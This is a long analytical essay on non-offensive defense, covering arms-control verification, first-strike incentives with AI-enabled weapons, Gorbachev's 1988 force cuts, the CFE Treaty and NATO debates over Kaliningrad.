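Erwin Müller's idea of leaving out a needed component would seem to achieve little if the component were trucks, because an army could use civilian ones. If a brigade uses 400 tons of supplies a day, ten brigades use 4,000. With trucks that carry 10 tons and make one round trip a day, the army needs 400 of them. If the advance goes so deep that a round trip takes three days, it needs 1,200, plus spares for those that break down or are destroyed. A medium-sized country has many times that number on its roads.

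Freight companies can supply trucks, but an invading army also needs bridges that crews can lay under fire and drivers trained to follow tanks across fields at night. A state that cheats must hide every missing part it adds, while its neighbor needs to find only one. If the cheater has an even chance of hiding each of three additions, and the chances are independent, it will hide all three only one time in eight. The chances would not be independent if a large exercise provided one excuse for all three. Even so, arms control has a good record with military equipment. Governments have managed to limit tanks, artillery and warships, even though all of them have many military uses.

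The counterargument is that changes in armies are easing the bottlenecks. A force of drones and light robots may need less fuel and lighter bridges than a tank division, and its spare parts come from civilian suppliers. Russia and Ukraine have each built and used more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Aarne and Petrie think governments could verify a cap on the mass production of military drones without special chips, but they have no answer for how to keep a large civilian fleet from being put to military use. Chips would be of little help with that problem, because they can hardly distinguish a drone dropping packages from one dropping bombs.

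Tighter inspections might not settle the matter. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and the doubters demand more access. He recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept. The ban signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. B's 30 days in the example above could be disputed in the same way, since a cautious general can always ask for 60.

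Physical bottlenecks seem to constrain a deep invasion, especially across rivers and against an enemy with aircraft. They seem to constrain a quick seizure of land near the border only weakly, and they hardly affect a drone strike. Negotiators should focus on bridging, mobile air defense and large stocks near the frontier, and treat truck counts and software promises as minor additions. If a future army could advance without this bulky equipment, there would be much less to count.

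Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. A state can, however, let others check its limits without waiting for a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets out a detailed procedure, proves its own compliance with open data and may invite independent observers. A Baltic government could publish where it keeps all its bridging equipment and let Swiss officers count it every month, even while NATO and Russia refuse to inspect each other. It could not do the same with its drones' software, because the officers would have no way of knowing what the government loaded after they left.

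## Does a defensive posture reduce a rival's reason to strike first?

Even if the inspections convince a government that its neighbor could not invade without months of visible preparation, the government might still attack. How tempted it is depends partly on what it would lose by waiting and what it would gain by moving first, and a defensive posture can change both.

The two probabilities in Fearon's inequality help separate these effects. Suppose state A changes its forces. Its chance of winning is p_f if it attacks first and p_s if its rival B does. If A gives up the means of invasion, p_f falls because A can achieve little by attacking, so B has less to fear from waiting. Scattering A's forces raises p_s because B can no longer destroy them in one blow, so B has less to gain from attacking. Afheldt's rules against posing a threat and offering targets therefore both narrow the gap between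 p_f and p_s.

The advantage of striking first is the same size for both states, because one side's gain from going first is the other's loss from going second. State A can therefore reduce both states' temptation to strike first by changing only its own forces.

B might also attack because it thinks A is about to, while A gets ready to attack because it thinks the same of B. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model this as a game in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. If attackers have the advantage, a state that expects an attack does best to attack too, even when both states would prefer peace. If defenders have the advantage, it does best to defend, so a false alarm no longer gives it a reason to attack. Fearon thinks two governments that want peace should be able to talk themselves out of such a standoff. That is plausible for a crisis lasting weeks, but less so when drones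 can reach their targets in minutes.

A strong defense discourages an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A scattered, hidden defense has a similar problem, because the secrecy that protects it also keeps a rival from seeing how strong it is.

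### Motives that a defensive posture leaves alone

Harmlessness does not restrain a government that simply wants its neighbor's land, so everything depends on whether the defense is strong enough. Bressler and colleagues distinguish four situations:

| | Attacking a peaceful neighbor does not pay | Attacking a peaceful neighbor pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have the advantage** | Security dilemma: peace or war, depending on what each side expects | Offensive war: both attack |
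| **Defenders have the advantage** | Stable deterrence: neither attacks | "Rope-a-dope": a state may attack against the odds |

The last of these names comes from the boxer Muhammad Ali, who in 1974 let George Foreman exhaust himself with punches before hitting back. Each state would rather be the defender, but a greedy enough state still attacks if the other stays peaceful.

Suppose a state holds half of a disputed stake worth 1. It has a 35 percent chance of taking all of it by force, and would lose 0.10 by fighting whether or not it won. It expects 0.25 from attacking, less than the 0.5 it already holds, so it doesn't attack. If it also wants the rest of its neighbor's territory, which it values at another 1, it expects 0.60 and attacks. Non-offensive defense makes attacking somewhat more attractive, because a defender that cannot invade cannot take the attacker's own territory if the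 attack fails.

Strong defenses still help deter a rival motivated by greed, because they lower its odds of success. Van Evera, another American theorist of war, argues that easy conquest helps explain other causes of war, including opportunistic expansion and first-strike advantage.

Preventive motives are also hard to remove, because they do not depend on a fear of invasion. In Fearon's example, German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. AI could create similar worries because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, an early lead could help a state develop still better AI and quickly change the balance of power. A neighbor's lack of offensive weapons will do little to reassure a rival that fears such a change.

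### Three invented pairs of states

The hypothetical pairs below use numbers to show how much the choice of weapons matters. In each pair, A and B have identical AI-armed forces, and each loses 0.10 of the value of what they are fighting over if they go to war, whoever wins. The numbers do not estimate any real military balance.

| Forces on both sides | A's chance if A attacks first | A's chance if B attacks first | Gap | Shares for A that keep the peace |
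|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-range border defenses only** | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| **The same, plus deep strike** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| **The same, plus one vulnerable control center each** | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.45 | None |

When states have only border defenses, attacking first makes defeat more likely, and a wide range of settlements can keep the peace. Deep-strike weapons let an attacker destroy launchers and depots on the first morning of a war. Peace is then possible only if the states divide what they are disputing almost equally.

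In the third pair, each side runs its defenses from a single center. A surprise attack has an even chance of destroying the center, and if it does, the attacker wins nine times in ten. If the center survives, the odds are the same as in the second pair. The attacker's overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.725. The gap is now more than twice the combined costs of 0.20, so no settlement holds.

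If both sides have deep strike, every settlement fails once the chance of destroying the center exceeds just one in seven. With three centers, each able to run the whole force and each with an even chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three would be one in eight, just below that threshold. But this assumes the attacks succeed or fail independently, and a flaw in shared software could disable all three centers at once.

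A fall in the cost of war is another danger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security experts, reports warnings that AI could lower the political costs of war because machines would take the risks. If the cost to each side fell from 0.10 to 0.04, the second pair would have no workable settlement, while the first pair would still have a wide range of settlements even if war cost nothing.

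Suppose that both states in the second pair have deep strike, and A alone gives it up. If A's defense stays as strong as before, its chance of winning when attacked remains 0.45, and its chance when attacking falls to 0.35. The range of shares for A that keep the peace grows from 0.45–0.55 to 0.25–0.55. B is no more tempted to attack, but it can demand more, because A will now accept a share as low as 0.25 rather than fight. If the critics are right that losing deep strike also weakens A's defense, and its chance when attacked drops to 0.35, the range becomes 0.25–0.45, and an equal split would no longer stop B from attacking.

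### Control centers worth a first blow

The SAS web had no central headquarters to destroy, but NATO's planned data network would make the connections between its members' sensors and launchers attractive targets. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that states could also threaten the data centers and power supplies that advanced AI depends on.

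A strike on such a center could unintentionally affect nuclear forces, because some states command them through the same systems as their conventional forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that this mixing could put nuclear systems at risk in a purely conventional war. A government that lost its links to its nuclear forces might not believe that the attacker had meant only to disable drones.

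Designers can make a command center a less tempting target by letting local units fight without it. Soldiers can do this if they have standing orders, but machines can do it only if someone has authorized them in advance to choose targets and fire.

### Automatic fire

Even very reliable machines make mistakes when there are enough of them. If a border has 1,000 automatic weapons, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of firing wrongly on any day, the chance of at least one false shot in a year is about 30 percent. People do not always catch such errors. Horowitz cites the American Patriot crews who trusted their system's wrong identifications in 2003 and fired on friendly forces.

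A shot fired by mistake is most dangerous if it lands across the border and triggers automatic fire there. Range limits can prevent this. If two facing belts of weapons each have a range of 10 kilometers and sit 10 kilometers back from the border, they cover their own territory but cannot hit the other side's. A mistake might still kill a farmer or a lost patrol, but it could not start an exchange of fire between the belts. Linking the belts to long-range launchers would remove this protection.

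Lonergan finds that speed and autonomy strengthen a threat but weaken the assurance that has to go with it. A rival has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back, and it may doubt this if nobody can stop the machines in time. Experiments in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) suggest that automation can make even nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. This tradeoff seems acceptable for a short-range barrier, since the rival can avoid the machines by staying out. It is much harder to justify for weapons that can hit the rival at home.

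Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the one the American and Soviet navies used to manage encounters at sea. Governments would tell each other about their deployments, making it easier to tell an accident from a deliberate act. He thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk only mildly, and that a version for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime, because outsiders can't see how autonomously a machine is operating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends crisis hotlines for clashes between drones.

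### Forces that move forward in a crisis

Møller warns that tanks returning to the border in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. This matters most when both sides see an advantage in striking first. Fearon argues that in 1914 the perceived advantage of moving first was so large that relatively few signals of intent were enough to commit both sides to war.

Drones do not solve the problem, because a defender will want to truck them to the threatened sector. The rival will see hundreds of trucks heading toward its border, and after Operation Spiderweb it would have good reason to worry about their contents. A defense already in place causes no such alarm, but it needs more weapons. Governments that rely on mobile reserves to save money will make crises more frightening.

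Troops could rehearse these movements openly in peacetime, along routes that stop well short of the border. The rival could then compare what it sees in a crisis with those rehearsals, although an aggressor could also use rehearsals as cover for preparing an attack.

### The danger of being half converted

A state that replaces its tank army with a defensive web will be vulnerable during the transition. Take the earlier example of two armies that can each mount an attack of strength 100 and repel one of 80. A wants to cut its offense to 40 and raise its defense to 120. If it scraps its tanks before the web is ready, its defense might fall to 60, which gives B a strong reason to attack before it recovers. If A builds the web first, its defense will reach 120 while its offense is still 100, so for a while it could invade B and repel any attack B made. B may therefore attack before the web is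 finished.

A can avoid both dangers by exchanging offense for defense in five equal steps:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's offense** | 100 | 88 | 76 | 64 | 52 | 40 |
| **A's defense** | 80 | 88 | 96 | 104 | 112 | 120 |

A is never weaker in defense or more threatening than at the start. From the second year A can no longer invade B, and from the third B can no longer invade A. These results assume that a partly built web is useful in proportion to its size, which is doubtful if the invader can drive around it. A could reduce that risk by finishing the web along the most likely invasion routes first.

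Fearon's theory suggests that converting to a purely defensive force should provoke less preventive war than an ordinary arms build-up. A state with such a force can use its new strength mainly to refuse demands rather than to make them, so a rival that is content with the present settlement loses little by waiting. A rival that had hoped to exploit its superiority would lose a lot by waiting, so it would have a reason to attack before the conversion was complete.

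Fearon also notes that a rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. A state converting to non-offensive defense could do this by scrapping its bridging equipment and long-range weapons early, provided its defense did not depend on them.

### Deep strike and confidence in surviving a first strike

Long-range weapons that a state keeps only for defense may also be able to destroy a rival's means of nuclear retaliation. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian heavy bombers, which can carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that fast autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command systems, which would pressure nuclear powers to react to increasingly ambiguous signs of attack.

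*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would have to be for a nuclear first strike to pay:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's ability to retaliate, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike. With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize has to be worth 910 to justify striking when π is 0.1, but only about 12 when π is 0.9. Sensors and weapons that make a disarming strike more likely to succeed can therefore make war much more tempting, even if their owner bought them for another purpose.

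Horowitz's account of AI and stability centers on this confidence. He expects states that trust their ability to retaliate to be cautious about using AI in nuclear systems. Vulnerable states, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more willing to automate because they fear losing their weapons before anyone can give a launch order. They could also automate because they expect AI to speed up a conventional defeat. Horowitz says there is still too little evidence to test his argument. If he is right, a neighbor that lacks the means for a quick invasion gives a vulnerable state one less reason to automate its nuclear response, but only if the neighbor also doesn't threaten that state's nuclear forces.

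Analysts also disagree about whether AI will make those forces easier to find. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century's worth of advances by 2040. Horowitz replies that locating a launcher is not enough, because it may have moved by the time a weapon arrives, and an attacker would have to hit all the launchers at nearly the same moment. Underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate. Lonergan also reports Edward Geist's view that AI may help the hiding side by making deception more effective.

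The designers of a defensive posture can avoid this dispute, though the posture cannot settle it, by keeping long-range weapons and the sensors that guide them away from nuclear bases. That is easier for Estonia than for the United States, whose conventional missiles can reach many kinds of target.

#### When a shield helps the attacker

Missile defenses can threaten a rival even though they destroy only things that are already flying. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that the better a country's missile defense is, the less thorough its own first strike has to be. A shield that can stop 60 missiles hardly matters against a rival with 500. But if a surprise attack has already destroyed 450 of them, the same shield might stop all the rest.

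Cost has been the main barrier to a missile shield that could neutralize a rival's arsenal. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to build more missiles than the shield can handle. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do so much of the engineering that a leading state could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's costs stayed the same. The rival might then expand its arsenal, rely more on launching at the first warning, or attack the leader's data centers before the lead became too large.

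*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to expect a slower change, since even a country with a perfect design for a missile shield would need factories to build it. For non-offensive defense, the speed of the change matters less than who holds weapons that could be used to attack from behind the shield. Interceptors that protect a city from conventional missiles don't help a country attack if it has no offensive weapons. In an alliance, however, one member may own the shield and another the nuclear missiles, and a rival will count them together.

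### Could a strong offense be better?

All of this assumes that states are better off when attacking is not worthwhile. Bressler, Trager and colleagues agree that a strong advantage for defense is best, but they argue that a large advantage for attack is second best and that states do worst in between, when neither attack nor defense has the edge. They therefore describe welfare as U-shaped across the range from defensive to offensive advantage.

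When defense has a large advantage, states can keep the peace with little military spending because small forces are enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, states have to spend more on weapons to keep the peace, and eventually they fight. When neither attack nor defense has a large advantage, army size has the most influence on who wins, so both sides arm heavily. When attack has a large advantage, moving first matters more than having a bigger army, and states spend less on preparing for war.

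Wars also get shorter as the advantage shifts from defense to attack. The model treats a war as a series of operations that ends when one is decisive. If defense has a ten-to-one advantage, ten out of eleven operations end in stalemate, and the average war takes 11 operations. It takes two if neither side has an advantage, and 1.1 if attack has a ten-to-one advantage. Napoleon invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. He gathered 685,000 to invade Russia, where distance and poor farmland favored the defender, and most of them died, deserted or were captured.

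A quick conquest can also end the rivalry for good. Qin Shi Huang used new siege weapons to unite China in nine years after more than two centuries of war, and the winners of Japan's civil wars brought a long peace. In the model, no one has to pay for armies after such a conquest. But welfare here means what a state expects before it knows whether it will win, and the loser gets nothing. A small country deciding how to defend itself therefore has little reason to count the savings that would follow its own conquest.

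The argument does contain a useful warning for advocates of non-offensive defense. A defense strong enough to prevent a quick defeat but too weak to deter an attack may produce a long and destructive war, as Ukraine's did after 2022. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the effect of new weapons on the balance between attack and defense as unsettled, though it reports signs in Ukraine of a shift toward defense. If new weapons are causing such a shift, a half-hearted defensive posture could leave a country near the worst point of the U, while a strong one could carry it past.

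Bressler and colleagues add that a country has no reason to attack if war would do it so much harm that even certain victory would not be worth it. They think nuclear weapons may protect many countries in this way, although effective missile defenses could undo that protection. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally cannot count on it, so their safety depends heavily on whether an attacker expects to win.

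## Would a rival believe it? The Soviet cuts, the CFE Treaty and NATO's eastern border

Advocates of non-offensive defense expected it to reassure a rival in two ways. The rival would see that its neighbor could not invade, and it would conclude that a government willing to give up an invasion army probably did not want to invade. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) challenges the second expectation. He argues that a government often has to prove its peaceful motives by taking steps that leave it more exposed if its rival turns out to be aggressive.

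Many theorists thought reassuring a rival was easiest when defense has the advantage and outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, the safest of Jervis's four situations. Montgomery thinks it is no easier there, because aggressive states will also choose defensive forces when defense has the advantage. Having such forces is therefore weak evidence that a state is peaceful.

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its neighbor is aggressive. Suppose also that defense has a big advantage, so a peaceful neighbor would build a defensive force nine times in ten and an aggressive one eight times in ten. Seeing such a force should lower the government's estimate that the neighbor is aggressive only from 50 to 47 percent. If neither attack nor defense had the edge, an aggressive neighbor might build a defensive force only three times in ten, while a peaceful one still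 would nine times in ten. Seeing one would then lower the estimate to 25 percent.

Montgomery adds that when defense has the advantage, a peaceful state has to make large concessions to reveal its motives. In the earlier example, two states have both rebuilt for defense, and each can mount an attack of strength 40 and repel one of 120. If one of them scraps a quarter of its offensive force, it gives up nothing an aggressor could have used, because an attack of 40 would fail anyway. To prove more, it might have to scrap the tanks it needs for counterattacks at home. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

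Montgomery's argument is awkward for the advocates, who were trying to create the conditions in which he expects reassurance to be hard. But his argument is about motives, and two neighbors that can each repel an attack three times as large as the other can mount do not need to know each other's motives to get through a crisis. Motives matter more if a neighbor could quickly convert its forces for attack, for example by changing their software.

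How a state came to have a defensive force also affects what a rival can infer from it. A state that scraps an invasion army gives up something an aggressor would want to keep, while Estonia reveals little about its intentions by not having an army it could never have afforded. The Soviet Union had the largest invasion army in Europe in the 1980s, so its cuts are the best historical test.

### How the ideas reached Moscow

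In January 1987 Vladimir Semyonov, an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn, invited Lutz Unterseher to lunch and asked for unpublished papers on restructuring armies. Unterseher suspected, correctly, that Semyonov worked for the KGB. He decided to let Moscow have the papers anyway, because he used only open sources and wanted Soviet analysts to read his work.

Knight could not find out who in Moscow had asked for them. He suspects Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of the institute that advised the Soviet government on the United States, or Lev Mendelevich, a senior Foreign Ministry official. As ambassador to Denmark, Mendelevich had told his staff to collect Western writing on non-offensive defense.

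Kokoshin is the better-documented link. He belonged to Anders Boserup's working group on conventional forces. The historian Matthew Evangelista interviewed him in 1990 and wrote that Unterseher's work particularly influenced him. Kokoshin's superior was Georgi Arbatov, who had served on the Palme Commission and could brief Gorbachev. Kokoshin also worked with Major General Valentin Larionov to revive the ideas of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for defensive strategies in the 1920s and 1930s. Many senior Soviet officers had fought against Germany, so they were more likely to accept a Russian idea than a German one.

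However, Knight found no clear evidence that Kokoshin or Larionov briefed Gorbachev in person. Knight is also a friend and collaborator of Unterseher's, which is partly why he concentrates on the SAS. He quotes the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, who found that even civilian Soviet experts were hostile to the Western debate at first and wrote about it more sympathetically only after Gorbachev took power. Most likely, Gorbachev had already decided to cut the army, and the Western designs helped his advisers work out which parts to cut.

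### From doctrine to tank divisions

In early 1986 Gorbachev told the Communist Party congress that Soviet forces should be limited to "reasonable sufficiency" and oriented toward defense. The Politburo and the Defense Ministry formally accepted the goal that year, although nobody had defined how much was sufficient. By 1988 the Warsaw Pact officially held that both alliances should shrink to equal, minimal forces that could not carry out an offensive.

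Snyder (1988) found in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, finished that June, that support for the new doctrine came mainly from civilians. Soviet officers agreed that defensive operations were sometimes useful but warned against passivity. They wanted to keep a strong ability to counterattack and saw no need to restructure their forces. General Galvin was making much the same case for NATO. Snyder also wondered whether the civilians cared as much about carrying out the doctrine as about announcing it.

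Western governments had similar doubts. In a March 1987 speech, NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington (1987), said that almost no concrete actions had followed the new Soviet language. He called the recent troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and Mongolia political tokens with no military importance.

Gorbachev took much more concrete action on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union. These cuts included withdrawing 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disbanding six tank divisions stationed there.

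Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units, and to reorganize the Soviet divisions remaining in Eastern Europe for defense and remove many of their tanks. An invading army would have needed those units and tanks. Removing the river-crossing units resembled Erwin Müller's proposal to leave out a part that an offensive requires.

The Soviet Union did all this without a treaty, after more than a decade of fruitless talks. In a 1988 article, Kokoshin and Larionov had noted that some Western specialists wanted NATO to go first in the hope that the Warsaw Pact would follow.

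### How the West read the cuts

Ronald Reagan had changed his mind about the Soviet Union before the speech. After visiting Moscow in May 1988, he said his description of it as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. By then Gorbachev had accepted the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles but had not yet announced any large cut to his armies in Europe.

Yarhi-Milo's explanation, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, is that political leaders judge a rival's intentions by their own theories and by vivid, personal experiences, while intelligence agencies rely on military strength, which they are best at measuring. She adds in the abstract that leaders sometimes ignore steps that require a large sacrifice from a rival and pay more attention to more vivid steps that require less.

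Jimmy Carter's administration shows the difference. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention military capabilities, although the Soviet Union was in the middle of a large build-up. Carter did not see the Soviet Union as expansionist until it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal by Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met that summer. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets had invaded mainly for defensive reasons. American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all judged them by Soviet military strength.

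If Yarhi-Milo is right, a defensive posture is more likely to persuade a rival's analysts than its president, because a dispersed web of infantry is not vivid. Gorbachev's cuts had a better chance of persuading politicians because he announced them himself, to a worldwide audience.

Analysts were hard to persuade too. During Reagan's second term, American intelligence reports indicated that Gorbachev was not genuinely interested in cooperation, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. Six days before the UN speech, in an assessment that Knight quotes, the CIA predicted bold and possibly unilateral Soviet moves. It expected them to put NATO on the defensive and to have "substantial propaganda value" with the Western public, so it already had a reason to distrust the kind of step Gorbachev then took.

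The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was skeptical of the speech. Its paper *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts encouraging but vague, noted that the Soviet bloc would still have large advantages in tanks, planes and artillery, and urged the next administration to press Moscow for details. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and spent several months reviewing policy toward the Soviet Union before making a substantial offer of his own.

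In May 1989 Bush agreed to include aircraft and helicopters in the talks on conventional forces, as the Soviet Union had wanted, but NATO gave up much less than the Soviet Union did. Jervis describes the view of some historians that the United States never really responded in kind, and instead answered each Soviet concession with further demands until the Soviet bloc, and then the Soviet Union itself, fell apart. Bush's agreement makes that view too strong for conventional forces. Snyder had warned that Gorbachev's interest in defensive strategies might be short-lived if the West did not meet him halfway.

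These reactions fit part of Montgomery's argument. The 1988 cuts did not leave the Soviet Union vulnerable, so skeptics could discount them. Larger concessions were more convincing, especially Gorbachev's decision not to send troops when the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. Even those did not expose the Soviet Union to invasion, because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons therefore let a state make concessions large enough to be believed without risking its survival, but Lithuania and Ukraine do not have that protection.

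Cutting an army can also fail to reassure rivals if the government makes other threats at the same time. Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts are another of Montgomery's examples. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by about a third, explaining that nuclear missiles had made so many soldiers unnecessary. That explanation gave Western governments little reason to feel safer.

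### Peaceful motives or an empty treasury?

Gorbachev may have cut his army because he could no longer afford it. Knight puts the military's share of the Soviet economy at 15 to 25 percent. Within months of taking power in 1985, Gorbachev was talking publicly about economic stagnation, falling living standards and excessive military spending.

Snyder also points to domestic causes. Soviet industry had grown by putting more and more labor and raw materials to work, and by the 1980s there was little of either left to add. Further growth required greater efficiency, more trade and a smaller military budget, all of which were easier with stable relations with the West. Gorbachev's main supporters were educated professionals who wanted such changes, while the armed forces had lost much of their political influence. In Snyder's account, Gorbachev and his aides still thought the United States was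 innately hostile but believed Soviet restraint could make it less aggressive.

The need to save money explains the size and timing of the cuts better than it explains the choice of units. A government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded half-manned divisions deep inside the Soviet Union and kept its best tank divisions in East Germany. But the SAS had always argued that offensive forces are especially expensive, so a government might get rid of tank divisions either because it was poor or because it was peaceful. Cutting the river-crossing units is better evidence of a wish to reassure, because it probably saved little money and an invasion would have depended on those units.

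How long the cuts would last mattered more to a neighbor than why Gorbachev had made them. Economic need could therefore be more reassuring than good intentions, since a new leader might disagree with Gorbachev but would face the same budget limits. Snyder wanted the West to bargain for lasting changes in the Soviet Union's offensive forces while it had the chance.

### The treaty of 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, was the result of that bargaining. When the two alliances agreed in January 1989 on what to negotiate, they gave priority to removing the ability to launch a surprise attack or start a large offensive. This was close to the "structural inability to attack" that West Germany's Social Democrats had called for. Twenty-two countries signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural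 Mountains:

| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| **Battle tanks** | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| **Armored combat vehicles** | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| **Artillery pieces** | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| **Combat aircraft** | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| **Attack helicopters** | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The equal ceilings required very unequal cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe* describes a NATO proposal to bring both sides to 10 percent below NATO's existing level, which meant the Warsaw Pact would make most of the cuts. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, written when the treaty was nearly complete, predicted that in many categories the Pact would dismantle as many as ten weapons for every one NATO dismantled. It also predicted that the West would have months of warning instead of days if Soviet forces tried to rebuild.

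Equal numbers of tanks alone would not have made a surprise attack unattractive, but other rules made one harder. Each alliance could keep only 16,500 of its tanks in active units and had to store the rest. Its active units could have no more than 740 armored bridge-laying vehicles. Separate limits for different zones made it harder to gather forces near a likely front. The treaty put no limit on mines, anti-tank missiles or fortifications, so a state could replace its tanks with something like the SAS web.

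Every year, members told one another what weapons they had and where they kept them. Inspectors could visit a set number of declared sites each year, and the host could not refuse. They could also ask to search other areas, but the host could refuse. They could watch any member destroy its surplus weapons, and by 1996 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000.

The Soviet Union tested the treaty from the start. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to coastal defense and claimed that their tanks, though unchanged, no longer counted. Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count them.

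#### How it fell apart

The treaty balanced two alliances, but one of them dissolved in 1991, before the limits took effect. Several of its former members joined NATO from 1999 onward. Meanwhile, Russia was fighting in Chechnya, in a zone where the treaty allowed it relatively few heavy weapons.

In 1999 the members signed a new version with limits for each country instead of each alliance. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova as it had promised. Russia complained that the Baltic states had joined NATO without joining the treaty, so no limit applied to the forces NATO could station there. Russia stopped taking part in December 2007, eight months before its war with Georgia. Most NATO members stopped sending Russia data in 2011. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023, and NATO governments announced they would suspend the treaty.

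The CFE Treaty's tank limits would not have prevented the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty allowed Russia about 6,400 tanks west of the Urals, but Russia's entire army had only about 3,000 in active service when it attacked Ukraine. Limits meant to stop one alliance from overrunning another still leave a large country with enough weapons to attack a neighbor, which is the problem with large states that Møller had identified.

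The CFE Treaty still shows that rivals can agree on which heavy weapons make an invasion possible, then count and destroy them. But it lost much of its value once the political conditions behind it were gone.

### "Take that down from the ground"

Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast, has no land connection to the rest of Russia. General Donahue launched NATO's border plan in a speech in Wiesbaden, Germany, on 16 July 2025. He said the allies could now "take [Kaliningrad] down from the ground" with unheard-of speed.

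News reports disagreed about what he meant. The Kyiv Independent's *US general says NATO could seize Russia's Kaliningrad with 'unheard of' speed* presented the remark as a claim that NATO could capture the territory. Donahue repeated the claim two days later on Fox News, speaking about the area that Russian air defenses and missiles cover from Kaliningrad. The network's report concluded that he was not directly threatening the territory.

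The narrower reading fits his speech better, because he was explaining how ground forces could break through such defenses. But it would do little to reassure a Russian planner, since destroying those defenses would also be the first step in capturing Kaliningrad.

Leonid Slutsky, who headed the foreign affairs committee of Russia's parliament, said Russia would treat an attack on Kaliningrad as an attack on the whole country and might respond with nuclear weapons. Sergei Muratov, a member of a parliamentary defense committee, called the threat to Kaliningrad essentially a declaration of war.

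NATO has a defensive reason for wanting this ability, since it would help get reinforcements to the Baltic states. The only land route from Poland is a strip less than 60 miles long between Kaliningrad and Russia's ally Belarus. The weapons that would let reinforcements through would also leave Kaliningrad exposed, the same problem that Britain's navy posed for Germany before 1914.

### The dispute in 2026

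In September 2026 the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Kaliningrad had "practically no troops" and that Vladimir Putin perhaps should not be so sure that NATO would leave it alone. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Sikorski urges stronger exercises near Kaliningrad to draw Russian troops from Ukraine* (2026) reports that he wanted exercises aggressive enough to make Putin uncertain and force him to move soldiers away from Ukraine. Sikorski said no when asked whether NATO should seize the territory.

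His proposal is the opposite of non-offensive defense. Such exercises might help Ukraine, but only by making Russia's leaders more worried about an invasion that NATO says it does not intend.

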